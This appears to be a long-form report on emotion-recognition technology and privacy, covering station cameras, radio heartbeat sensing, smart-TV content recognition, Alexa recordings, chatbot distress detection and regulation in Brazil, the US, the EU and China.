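Both sides appealed. Idec (2023) reports that on 10 May 2023 the state appeal court upheld the ruling against ViaQuatro and raised the damages to 500,000 reais, payable to a public fund. The company could still appeal further. The original order protected 350,000 people, according to Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*, so the increased damages come to about 1.4 reais per person. A large company could easily treat that as a cost of doing business, so the order to get consent probably matters more than the damages.

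### Whether a sign gives commuters a choice

A sign at the entrance would have resolved one of the judge's objections, that passengers didn't know about the cameras. It would not have satisfied her order, which requires both information and consent. Some laws also require notice, as a later section explains.

A station operator can't tell whether passengers have agreed to emotion cameras just because they walk in. A woman who arrives ten minutes before her train might read a sign that says, "Cameras here estimate your mood to improve our advertising." If she objects, she can walk to another station, take a slower bus or cover her face, but she will probably go in. So will a man who doesn't mind the cameras and a tourist who can't read the sign. A commuter faces this choice twice a day, and refusing on the way to work could make her late.

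ViaQuatro's passengers could in principle have avoided the analysis by not looking at the screens, which is easier than avoiding a ticket barrier. But to do so deliberately, they would have had to know that looking triggered it.

An operator could offer passengers a real choice by leaving the camera off until they touch the screen to take part. At ticket barriers, it could provide camera-free lanes that are just as quick and mark them clearly before the queue begins. Either design would leave the operator with fewer people to measure, and those who took part might differ from those who didn't, but ordinary surveys have the same problem.

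Consent is even harder to obtain when the passengers are children. Instituto Alana, a Brazilian children's rights organisation, joined the São Paulo case to advise the court on children's interests. A camera meant to exclude children would first have to analyse their faces to estimate their age.

### Screening 10,000 passengers for anger

Station operators might also want to find angry passengers before a fight starts. Neither Network Rail nor ViaQuatro is known to have tried this, but a hypothetical example shows what would happen. Suppose 10,000 passengers pass a camera in a day and 100 of them are angry. The software flags 80% of the angry passengers and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

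| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not angry | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alerts are correct, or about 7.5%. If staff spent one minute on each, they would need almost 18 hours a day, including more than 16 hours on people who weren't angry. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of the passengers who weren't angry.

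The assumption that the camera would find 80% of angry people is also optimistic. By Barrett's estimate, a camera that relied on scowls would find only about 25 of the 100. With the same number of false alarms, about one alert in 40 would be correct. Most angry people don't attack anyone, so the share of alerts that prevented violence would be much smaller. The false alarms might also affect some groups more than others, given the racial differences found in commercial face analysis.

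How much false alarms matter depends on what staff do next. Cisco planned to test a camera for people at risk of suicide, based on a simple rule already in use at the railway operator MTR: alert staff if someone stays unusually long in a particular place, such as the end of a platform. The rule would flag trainspotters too, but a member of staff who asks one of them whether he is all right has done little harm. The response to suspected aggression could be a search or removal from the station. (The camera for the suicide trial failed, and nobody replaced it, partly because Euston station saw no value in the test.)

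### Whether totals are good enough

ViaQuatro replied to such objections that it wanted statistics about its audience, not information about individuals. Network Rail's trial had similar aims, since satisfaction and advertising revenue depend on passengers as a group. This argument has some merit, because a wrong label does little direct damage if nobody acts on it. Cowen and colleagues also found that averaging over many viewers of the same video greatly improved estimates of what it typically made people feel.

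An advertising screen comes fairly close to those conditions. ViaQuatro could have switched between two advertisements at random and compared how many people smiled during each. Passengers smiling at a friend's joke would have added about equally to both counts, so the comparison could have been useful even if the software often misread individuals.

Measuring how satisfied or angry passengers are is harder, because an error that affects everyone doesn't average out. In the example above, the software flags 10.7% of passengers when only 1% are angry. An operator that knew both error rates could correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two detection rates:

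(10.7% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 1%

But suppose low winter sun makes people squint, and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 11%. The software then flags about 11.7% of passengers, and the same correction estimates that 2.4% are angry. If anger had doubled instead, the software would have flagged only 11.4%. The operator would conclude that anger had more than doubled, when only the light had changed. Network Rail couldn't have made even the basic correction, because Cisco had no measured error rates for the emotion estimates.

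A survey would avoid this problem. Asking 400 randomly chosen passengers whether they were satisfied would give a sampling margin of error of about five percentage points. People in a hurry might refuse, which would bias the result, but those who answered would have agreed to take part and would be describing their own feelings.

The argument about totals also applies only to the system's output. The software must still capture and analyse each face to produce a total, and in Network Rail's trial the pictures were analysed outside the station. If only three people pass a camera in an hour late at night, a total of one sad woman in her twenties comes close to describing an individual.

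Operators can collect some totals without recording recognisable faces. Loughborough University's 2026 announcement, *New AI-powered train monitoring system could help reduce overcrowding on UK railways*, describes a system that estimates how crowded each carriage is. Instead of conventional video, it records only depth, meaning how far away each surface is. This is enough to count people but wouldn't measure satisfaction, though it is unclear whether Network Rail's cameras could measure that either.

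### Station cameras in 2026

Network Rail's current plans concentrate on events and behaviour. Its *Rail Industry Visual Safety & Security Systems Strategy* (2026) shortlists uses of AI such as detecting trespass, crime, crowding and people who may be at risk of suicide, but not estimating passengers' emotions. Network Rail proposes to use surveys and the tone of media coverage to find out whether people feel safer.

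The strategy forecasts that "behavioural analysis" will be in wide use within two years. The term could cover anything from detecting that someone has climbed a fence to guessing that they are agitated, depending on how operators define it. Network Rail expects cameras and related systems to stay in place for 7 to 15 years, but the software on them can change much sooner.

Police use of face recognition is also growing. In 2026, British Transport Police extended a trial of the technology to London Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). The system compares passing faces with a watchlist. Privacy groups quoted in TechRadar's *If you visit the London Underground, your face may be scanned* object that it "treats the public like suspects". It identifies people and does not estimate their feelings. However, it needs a clear view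 of the face, which Cisco found was also essential for estimating age, sex and emotion. Cameras installed for either face recognition or emotion estimation could therefore make the other easier.

Chinese companies are making much bolder claims to police forces. At a trade fair in Beijing in June 2026, they exhibited cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation" (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Some of the systems are reportedly already used in investigations and detention facilities (이, 2026, *얼굴 한 번 봤을 뿐인데…성격·충성도·범죄 성향까지 판별한다는 AI 등장*). But vital signs can't reveal a motive, because an innocent suspect can be frightened too.

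## Televisions, speakers and radio sensors in the home

A television or speaker may be in a room with the same people for years, whereas a station camera records a passing commuter for only seconds. Some home sensors also work without a view of the face. In 2016, researchers at MIT built a radio device that estimated people's emotions from tiny body movements, without a camera or anything worn on the skin.

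### Finding a heartbeat in a radio echo

*Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* (Zhao, Adib and Katabi, 2016) describes EQ-Radio, a system that transmits a weak radio signal and times its reflections. Reflections from nearer objects return sooner, so the software can separate two people in a room and follow one of them. It discards reflections from furniture because furniture doesn't move.

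The phase of the returning wave, meaning its position in its cycle, depends on how far the wave has travelled: φ = 2π*d* ÷ λ, where *d* is the distance and λ is the wavelength, here about 4.7 centimetres. If a breath moves the chest by 5 millimetres, the round trip changes by 10 millimetres, which shifts the phase by about 76 degrees. A heartbeat that moves the skin by a tenth of a millimetre shifts the phase by only about 1.5 degrees, so breathing hides the pulse.

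The software makes the pulse easier to detect by using acceleration instead of distance. In a smooth back-and-forth movement of a given size, acceleration grows with the square of the rate, so the signal from a heart beating 75 times a minute becomes 25 times stronger relative to the signal from lungs filling 15 times a minute. The heartbeat signal gains even more because each beat is a sudden jolt.

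The software then has to find where each beat starts. An electrocardiogram has a sharp peak for every beat, but the shape of a beat in the radio signal varies with the person's body and posture. If the software knew the shape, it could find the beats, and if it knew where the beats were, it could average them to get the shape. EQ-Radio alternates between the two. It cuts the signal into segments that match a template as closely as possible, averages those segments into a better template, and repeats this until nothing changes, usually after about eight rounds. Formally, it minimises

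Σ ‖*s*ᵢ − ω(μ, |*s*ᵢ|)‖²

where *s*ᵢ is a segment, μ is the template and ω stretches or shrinks the template to the segment's length. By default, a beat must last between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds, so a pulse above 120 or below 50 falls outside the limits.

Zhao and colleagues compared the result with electrocardiograms from 30 people, covering more than 130,000 heartbeats. The intervals between beats averaged 740 milliseconds, and the average error was 3.2 milliseconds. At ten feet, or with the person's back to the device, the typical error was still below 8 milliseconds. These errors are far smaller than the worst errors of the watches described earlier, but the people in this test sat still, and the method doesn't work when somebody is walking around.

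### Twelve people and four emotions

For the emotion test, 12 people, half of them with acting experience, sat alone in a conference room and tried to make themselves feel joy, pleasure, sadness and anger, using memories, music, photos and videos they had chosen beforehand. Afterwards they reported when they had felt each emotion, and the researchers kept only the data from those periods, a total of 400 two-minute recordings. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

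| | Trained on the same person | Tested on new people |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-Radio | 87.0% | 72.3% |
| Electrocardiogram | 88.2% | 73.2% |

The radio sensor performed almost as well as electrodes on the skin, so most of the errors must come from inferring emotion from the heartbeat.

The labels are better than those in many laboratory studies because they are based on what people said they felt. But someone who works at feeling angry for two minutes, alone and undisturbed, produces a purer example of anger than an angry parent cooking dinner. The figure for new people also depends on readings taken from each person in a neutral state on the same day, which EQ-Radio subtracts to allow for coffee, sleep and general mood. A device in a living room would therefore need such readings from every visitor, and a way to confirm that the visitor's state was neutral.

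The 87% accuracy may also be somewhat high because Zhao and colleagues held out only one two-minute recording at a time for testing. The training data could therefore include other recordings from the same spell of sadness.

They also ran video of the participants' faces through Microsoft's emotion software, which recognised a neutral state 98% of the time, joy or pleasure 47%, sadness 11% and anger 2%. Sitting alone probably made the participants' faces less expressive, and the software had no neutral recording of each person to compare with. Still, the result shows why a heartbeat sensor could be more intrusive than a camera, since even people who can keep a straight face can't keep their pulse steady at will.

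### What radio products report

Progress since then has been slow. *Deep learning framework for subject-independent emotion detection using wireless signals* (2020) reported 71.67% accuracy with radio signals, close to EQ-Radio's result on new people four years earlier. Accuracy was the same with an electrocardiogram, which again suggests that better radios won't help much.

Some early coverage made the technology sound closer to the market than it was. Zhao and colleagues used a purpose-built radio that swept across 1.79 gigahertz every four milliseconds, but Campus Technology's *MIT Teaches Wireless Routers to Know How You're Feeling* (2016) credited signals from "the closest wireless router". The radio's wide sweep can separate reflections about 8 centimetres apart. By the same calculation, a common 80-megahertz Wi-Fi channel can only separate reflections almost two metres apart.

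Home routers can detect motion. A router and a stationary device, such as a printer, constantly exchange signals that bounce off the walls and furniture. When somebody walks through the room, the reflections change, and software reports motion. Comcast, an American internet provider, introduced this kind of feature for its customers' routers. It can show that something moved, but it can't identify the person or tell how they felt.

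No widely sold radio sensor for the home appears to report emotions today. Google's second Nest Hub, a bedside display, uses radar to track movement and breathing during sleep, but not emotion. Robohub reported in 2016 that Dina Katabi, one of EQ-Radio's inventors, planned to add emotion detection to her company Emerald's device for detecting and predicting falls among elderly people.

A motion log can still be used to guess at someone's mood. Research on phones and watches found that irregular sleep is weakly associated with depression, and a router that detects movement at 3 a.m. every day provides a rough record of sleep. This record is less reliable than a watch's because the movement could come from anyone in the household or from a large dog.

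### LG's emotional audiences

Companies already sell television advertisers claims about the emotions of people at home. In April 2025, LG Ad Solutions (2025) announced a multi-year deal to license a "Large Emotion Model" from Zenapse, an American marketing company. The announcement mentioned 200 million LG televisions worldwide.

StreamTV Insider's *LG brings ‘emotionally aware’ targeted advertising to CTV via Zenapse* reports that Zenapse's software classifies the emotional context of each episode from public information about its script and plot. It then groups viewers by what they watch, using LG's viewing records from about 45 million televisions in the United States. Advertisers can buy access to groups with names such as "goal-driven achievers" or "emotionally engaged planners".

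Zenapse adds its own profiles of consumers. In The Agile Brand Guide's *Expert Mode*, Zenapse executive Joshua Goldberg says that the model learned from six billion consumer interactions and rates people on traits such as whether they prefer to spend or save. None of these descriptions includes a camera, microphone or pulse sensor that reads the viewer, although the headline of heise online's *LG* was about televisions that would monitor viewers' emotions.

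Advertisers can measure viewers' reactions more directly. The BBC used webcams to scan the faces of 5,153 study participants for happiness, fear, puzzlement and other reactions to online advertisements, according to Fortune (2016). That method has all the weaknesses of facial analysis, but it collects data about a person's response. LG and Zenapse mostly estimate lasting values and motives rather than emotions, so an advertiser can't tell from the label "goal-driven achiever" whether a viewer is bored or delighted when an advertisement appears.

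The plot of a programme is also a poor guide to a viewer's feelings. Horror fans, for example, may watch frightening films to relax after work. If a father watches cookery programmes and his daughter watches a crime series on the same television, its record combines their viewing as if they were one person.

Goldberg says that some clients' conversion rates, the share of visitors who buy, rose by as much as 400%. That would raise a rate of 2%, which he calls common, to 10%. The figure comes from someone selling the product, and even a real increase wouldn't prove that the model correctly inferred anyone's emotions, since a better-worded advertisement can also raise sales. In his most convincing example, Zenapse asked a fashion retailer's customers how they felt after buying something, rather than inferring it, and one in five answered "overwhelmed".

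### How a television recognises a programme

LG's viewing records come from automatic content recognition (ACR). The television takes a short sample of the sound or picture, reduces it to a compact code called a fingerprint, and sends the code to a server that matches it against known programmes.

*One LG TV mapped 38 devices on the network* (Rijo, 2026) describes the audio version, which independent researchers reconstructed for the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus from LG's software. The television cuts the sound into 40 pieces, each a tenth of a second long, uses a Fourier transform to find the frequencies in each, and combines the results into a fingerprint. Nobody can play the fingerprint back as a recording, but it is enough to identify an episode.

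Automatic content recognition (ACR) can cover content from any device connected by HDMI, including a games console or a laptop. In the Gamers Nexus tests, an LG television used only as a computer monitor sent no ACR data before anyone accepted the agreements. After someone accepted them, 44 of the television's 107 connections in a sample went to LG's ACR service. *LG TV sent street-level location to its ad arm* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a television used this way also sent its coordinates and the nearest major road 20 times a minute. LG rejects the investigation's central claims and says that content recognition is opt-in.

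The published estimate of 6.4 gigabytes a month for all traffic before consent is based on 8.9 megabytes in one hour, multiplied by the 720 hours in a month, which assumes the television is always on. A television that is on for four hours a day would send about a sixth of that.

*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) reports on a wider test at Northeastern University, in which researchers monitored 12 televisions from 10 manufacturers. Most stopped contacting suspected ACR servers when the researchers opted out, but sets from Samsung, Roku and Vizio continued to some extent. The researchers couldn't confirm what the traffic contained because it was encrypted, and Vizio says it was routine diagnostics. The researchers also found a security flaw in Vidaa, the software on Hisense and some other televisions. The flaw let them receive ACR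 messages from more than a million televisions in three hours, each with an identifier that the owner can't reset.

### The Texas lawsuits

In December 2025, Texas sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over automatic content recognition (ACR). According to The Record's *Texas sues 5 smart TV manufacturers over data collection practices*, the state sued under its law against deceptive trade practices, arguing that the companies collected viewing data without people's knowledge or consent. SlashGear's *Texas Sues Major Smart TV Companies Over Spying Software Claims* reports the allegation that manufacturers turned ACR on by default or steered buyers into accepting it through confusing setup screens.

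Samsung settled in February 2026. It agreed not to collect ACR data without informed consent and to add clear consent screens, according to Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026). LG reached a similar agreement in May that requires a pop-up notice and a simple way to opt out. The cases against the other three companies were still pending in May.

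Private claims have had less success. A federal judge in California dismissed most of a proposed class action against Sony over viewing data and left two claims standing, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. In Portugal, the consumer group Citizens Voice has asked the courts to investigate LG's televisions, according to TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*.

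The Texas cases concern viewing data, not emotion. But ACR supplies much of the data for LG's emotional audiences, so a viewer who refuses ACR also withholds that data. Whether accepting it is an informed choice depends on how the request is worded. A viewer who reads "We use viewing information to recommend programmes" wouldn't expect a profile of their motives.

### What Alexa keeps

Smart speakers record speech, which is more personal than a list of programmes. When an Amazon Echo detects its wake word, usually "Alexa", it starts to record, and Amazon keeps both the sound and a written transcript. In 2023, the US government sued Amazon over how it handled these recordings, particularly children's. The case didn't involve emotion inference, but it shows that privacy depends heavily on the default setting, how long the company keeps the data, and what else it uses them for. Most owners never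 examine these decisions.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Amazon kept Alexa recordings forever unless someone deleted them, although it needed each one for only a few seconds to answer a request. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles. Amazon also used the recordings to improve Alexa, and the complaint noted that children's speech was especially valuable for this because it differs from adults'.

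Until mid-2019, according to the complaint, when a user deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript, which no longer appeared on the user's screen. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to the recordings, though roughly half of them had no business need for it.

Amazon settled for $25 million, about 35 minutes of revenue based on the annual figure in the complaint. The other terms may matter more. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must delete children's profiles that have been unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, and must honour requests for deletion.

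Until 28 March 2025, owners of three Echo models could have their requests processed on the device, so the sound never left the house. Amazon then ended this option and moved those owners to "don't save recordings", which sends the sound to Amazon's servers and deletes it after processing (The Washington Times, 2025). BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes Amazon's explanation that its new generative AI features need the cloud's processing power.

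The new setting limits retention, but an owner can't check that it works. With local processing, she could watch her network traffic and see that no recording went out. Now she has to trust Amazon to delete the recording, and the complaint gives her reason to be cautious. Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, reports that refusing storage also disables voice ID, which distinguishes one person's voice from another's. A family that wants the device to recognize a child's voice and treat the child differently from an adult may therefore have to let Amazon keep recordings.

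### The rest of the household

One person usually sets up a device and accepts its terms for everyone in the home. Suppose a woman buys a television, agrees to ACR and shares the flat with her partner and a lodger. The lodger's late-night viewing goes into the same record as hers, and he may receive advertisements based on her supposed motives. He could look for the privacy menu, but he may not feel entitled to change the settings on her television.

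Radio sensing would make this harder to notice. A guest can see a television and usually spot a camera, but a radio sensor can sit inside a router and take measurements without touching anyone. EQ-Radio could isolate one person's heartbeat while others were in the room. A recorder worn by a guest captures the household only during the visit, whereas a household sensor builds up a record of everyone who lives there.

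The account holder's access to the data can be more dangerous than the company's. Alexa's privacy settings let users view and hear past recordings, so a controlling man with the account password could check what his wife had asked the speaker. He could also use motion alerts to learn when she left the house. An emotion label would give him more power even if it were wrong, because he could cite "angry at 9 p.m." as proof in an argument and she would have no way to rebut it.

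Parents have a better claim to review a child's recordings. A father may need to know what a speaker has told his six-year-old, and US law on children's online privacy protects children under 13 from companies by giving parents control over their data. Amazon cited parents' wish to review old recordings as one reason for keeping them forever, which the complaint rejected as unnecessary. But a twelve-year-old who asks a speaker whether her parents are getting divorced might not want either of them to hear the question, and the law does little to keep it from them.

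AI toys make the problem worse because they encourage children to confide in them. A talking bear with a chatbot can work much like a children's smart speaker, with a microphone, a remote server, a transcript and an app for the parent. Amazon's children's service already had a feature that saved things a child asked it to remember. A toy company that stored such conversations could run emotion inference on the text years later, without adding a sensor or asking for permission again. The parents of the child who owns the bear also cannot consent on behalf of a friend who comes to play and tells it a secret.

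## Chatbots and voice assistants that judge how a user feels

Many people type their feelings into a chatbot, so a company can infer emotions from the text without a camera, microphone or pulse sensor. A few written sentences can also be more informative than sensor data, as the diary entries in the PULSE study were. The EU's AI Act treats typed text differently from faces and voices, as the next section explains.

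### How an estimate changes the reply

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has lost her job, and an hour later, at two in the morning, types "I'm fine, just tired." The second message gives little cause for concern by itself, but the language model generates its reply from the whole conversation, and the earlier message makes sympathetic wording more likely. The model doesn't have to label her "sad" to do this. The conversation can also indicate what she needs. If she has already ignored two suggestions about job-hunting, comfort is probably more useful than a third suggestion.

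A voice assistant can use a user's tone as well as her words, but only if its design preserves the tone. In the older design, one program transcribes her speech and passes only the transcript to the language model, so a trembling voice has no effect on the reply. Audio language models convert the sound itself into numbers and process them along with the words. Models that accept images can do the same with pictures from a camera.

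Developers also train models on examples of good replies to people in particular states. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two examples. In one, a user would rather talk to AI than to people, and the reply thanks them but encourages human contact. In the other, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests calming exercises and people to contact.

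A company can also run a separate classifier whose output triggers a fixed action. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations in which it detected signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). A classifier raises a further privacy concern because it produces a score that the company can store and use for something else, whereas a sympathetic reply leaves only the transcript.

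Companies also want their products to respond to milder feelings. The business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported from the World AI Conference in July on a tutoring program that changes its wording and pace according to a learner's mood and a ring that monitors its wearer's emotional health. Its reporter found that noise in the hall and visitors' passing expressions made the exhibits less accurate. Developers also have trouble getting enough well-labelled emotional data.

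### Scores on emotion tests

General-purpose models do better than chance on emotion tests, but often not by much. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos, some about the emotions of people on screen and others about how a scene would make viewers feel. On multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about viewers' feelings, the best model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 60.1%, while random guessing would score about 40%. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 54.7%, both tested without sound. GPT-5.4 helped draft the labels, which people then checked, so the test may favour it slightly.

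Audio seems to be the hardest input to use. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) reports scores of 55.6% for video, 54.8% for text and 47.2% for audio.

Responding to a user's emotions throughout a conversation is harder than labelling the emotion in a single clip. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) found that none of the models it tested matched people at reasoning about emotions over several turns. When a user was in an extreme emotional state, the models' replies rarely made them calmer. Using sound and video together was not clearly better than using whichever worked best alone. The models included small ones such as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so newer or larger models may do better.

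In the study of podcast monologues, human observers agreed poorly with the speakers' own ratings of how they felt, so even a model that matched human observers would often be wrong about what a user feels.

### When the words and the tone disagree

Tone of voice is most useful when it contradicts the words. Someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice may need more attention than someone who says "I'm furious" about a parking ticket. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example of an angry speaker who says, "Well done—now we're both trapped." A system that relies mainly on the transcript is likely to label this happiness.

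*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) tested whether three audio models could identify which of seven styles a speaker was using, such as whispering or laughing. Random guessing would score 14.3%. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 53.7%, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%. Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing, and a sentence about the weather as neutral in all seven. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) also found that models relied on words. They often defaulted to "neutral", and when words and tone clashed, they could detect the mismatch but not interpret it correctly.

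Those tests set up the conflict deliberately. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how much words and tone conflict in existing recordings. They placed each on three scales from −1 to 1: valence, arousal and dominance, which is how much in control a person seems. Suppose the words "well done" score 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, while the voice scores −0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The distance between them is

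√[(0.8 + 0.4)² + (0.1 − 0.7)² + (0.3 − 0.5)²] ≈ 1.36

A statistical model fitted to many such distances then converts each one into a probability that the words and voice conflict. These probabilities agreed fairly well with people's judgements (correlation 0.65). The score for the words is an average over single words, so "I'm not happy" may be scored as pleasant.

OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 reached 90.7% accuracy on acted sentences written to express one of six emotions, where the words alone often give the answer. But when the model was given the audio, it was more likely to make errors the more likely the words and the voice were to conflict. This was true of the acted sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and unscripted online monologues.

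The conflict didn't harm simpler classifiers that Jing and Laban trained on the same three scales, and may even have helped them. This suggests that the recordings contain usable information that the language models combine badly. However, the classifiers learned from labelled examples while the language models had only instructions, which could also explain the difference. Earlier research cited by Jing and Laban shows that people find such conflicts difficult too.

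### Why distress is the strongest case

Distress detection avoids many of these problems because it can rely mainly on what people write. If a man types that he plans to kill himself tonight, the software has to understand his sentence rather than guess at a hidden state. Indirect signs are harder to detect. Another user who asks how long his family could live on his savings could be suicidal or thinking about retirement.

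The possible benefit is also far greater than that of a tutor that speeds up when a pupil seems bored. A timely reply could give someone a crisis line when nobody they know is awake. If the first response is a gentle question, a mistake does little harm. The man can answer that he is planning his retirement, and the conversation can continue.

A service needs stronger evidence before it takes more intrusive action. Suppose a service has a million users in a week, of whom 1,500 show signs of planning suicide. Its detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its alerts would be right. That is acceptable if an alert leads to a kind question and a helpline number. If every alert led to a call to a relative or the police, nearly 10,000 people a week, including some who were only writing a sad story,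 would have to explain that they were not planning suicide.

Detection also has to work late in a long conversation, when a user may have revealed the most. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations as an area to improve. That October it estimated that its latest models behaved as intended more than 95% of the time in a test of difficult long conversations.

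### OpenAI's estimates

The 1,500 in a million comes from OpenAI. On 27 October 2025 it published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of three problems. City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the share with possible psychosis or mania into about 560,000 people a week, which implies roughly 800 million weekly users. The last column applies the same total to the other rows:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
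|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the total. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The share of users would be above 0.15% if it included these too.

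To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside experts review them, and used a system to flag matching conversations. Nobody interviewed the users, so the figures describe what people typed, not how many had a disorder, and they leave out anyone who was ill but didn't mention it to ChatGPT.

When a sign is this rare, even a small error rate can greatly change the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but it doesn't report the false positive rate or the share of real cases it finds. The estimates are good evidence that very large numbers of people bring serious distress to a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of the exact number.

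In OpenAI's automated tests, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. The figure rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. According to the addendum published with the update, OpenAI's new tests of mental health and emotional reliance used cases that existing models handled badly. The old scores on those tests were low partly for that reason, so the gains overstate the change in ordinary use.

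Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts may disagree about how software should respond even when it detects distress correctly.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. It also warned that its methods would change, so later figures may not be comparable with those from October 2025.

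### An assistant that uses a watch, a phone and earbuds

A text-only chatbot can help only after someone starts typing. *Doctors built an AI stress pal that picks body signals* (Mangalam, June 2026) describes an experimental AI assistant that combines data from a smartwatch, a phone and earbuds to detect changes in a person's emotional state. It then offers mental health support suited to them.

The weak results of the Leiden and EmoPhone studies suggest that an assistant that offers help without being asked would often do so at the wrong time. The idea is still attractive because people may be least likely to ask for help when they feel worst.

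The sensors could still help decide when to ask a question. If the watch records three short nights in a row, the assistant could ask how the owner is feeling and rely on the answer instead of the pulse. A wrong guess would then waste a few seconds of the owner's time. The privacy risk is greater than with a chatbot alone, because the same system would hold data on the owner's sleep and movements as well as their answers.

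### Whether China requires providers to detect emotions

China has gone further than most countries in making providers responsible for users' distress. Five of its government agencies issued rules for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

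The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published the first draft for comment on 27 December 2025. Article 11 explicitly required providers to be able to recognise users' states, to assess their emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide, a human had to take over the conversation.

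The final text contains neither the general duty to assess emotions nor the human takeover, as a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) shows. Article 13 instead requires providers to identify safety risks to users promptly while protecting their privacy. What they must do next depends on what they discover:

| What the provider discovers | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme mood swings | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
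| Clear signs of a threat to life, such as suicide, or a major financial loss | Intervene with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently that AI generates the replies |

A provider would have a weak argument that it had no duty to act on serious distress it never discovered, because Article 13 also requires it to identify risks, and Article 23 makes identifying users' extreme states part of the safety assessment. A service must carry out this assessment before launch and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the rules require "mandatory emotional distress detection". That is fair for emergencies, but providers don't have to score every user's everyday mood.

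Because providers have a duty to contact somebody, Article 12 requires them to collect a user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. Contacting that person could save a life, but it could also expose a teenager to a parent who is causing her distress. The rules contain no guidance for providers in that case.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes several limits on China's rules. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, although people may confide in those too. They probably don't cover foreign providers either. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000, and applies only when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Authorities can also order a service to stop, which would worry a large company more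 than the fine.

The rules also bar providers from passing conversations to third parties without the user's explicit consent, unless the law provides otherwise, and let users copy or delete their chat histories. The draft would have required separate consent before a provider trained a model on any conversation, but the final version requires it only for sensitive personal information.

Interviewed for *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), governance researcher Xin Yanyan says it is an open question how far providers should monitor users' condition. She also points out that a chatbot that recognises emotional needs can encourage people to reveal more. Giving a chatbot the ability to detect a crisis can therefore also increase the amount of information a company holds about its users.

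### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Such a record can outlast the company that collected it. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell its assets, including the conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors.

Some of the conversations were with "therapist" and "physician" characters and dealt with self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), each conversation was linked to the user's profile and IP address, along with a risk score if the company had flagged that user. These scores, which may have been created to protect users, were included in the data for sale.

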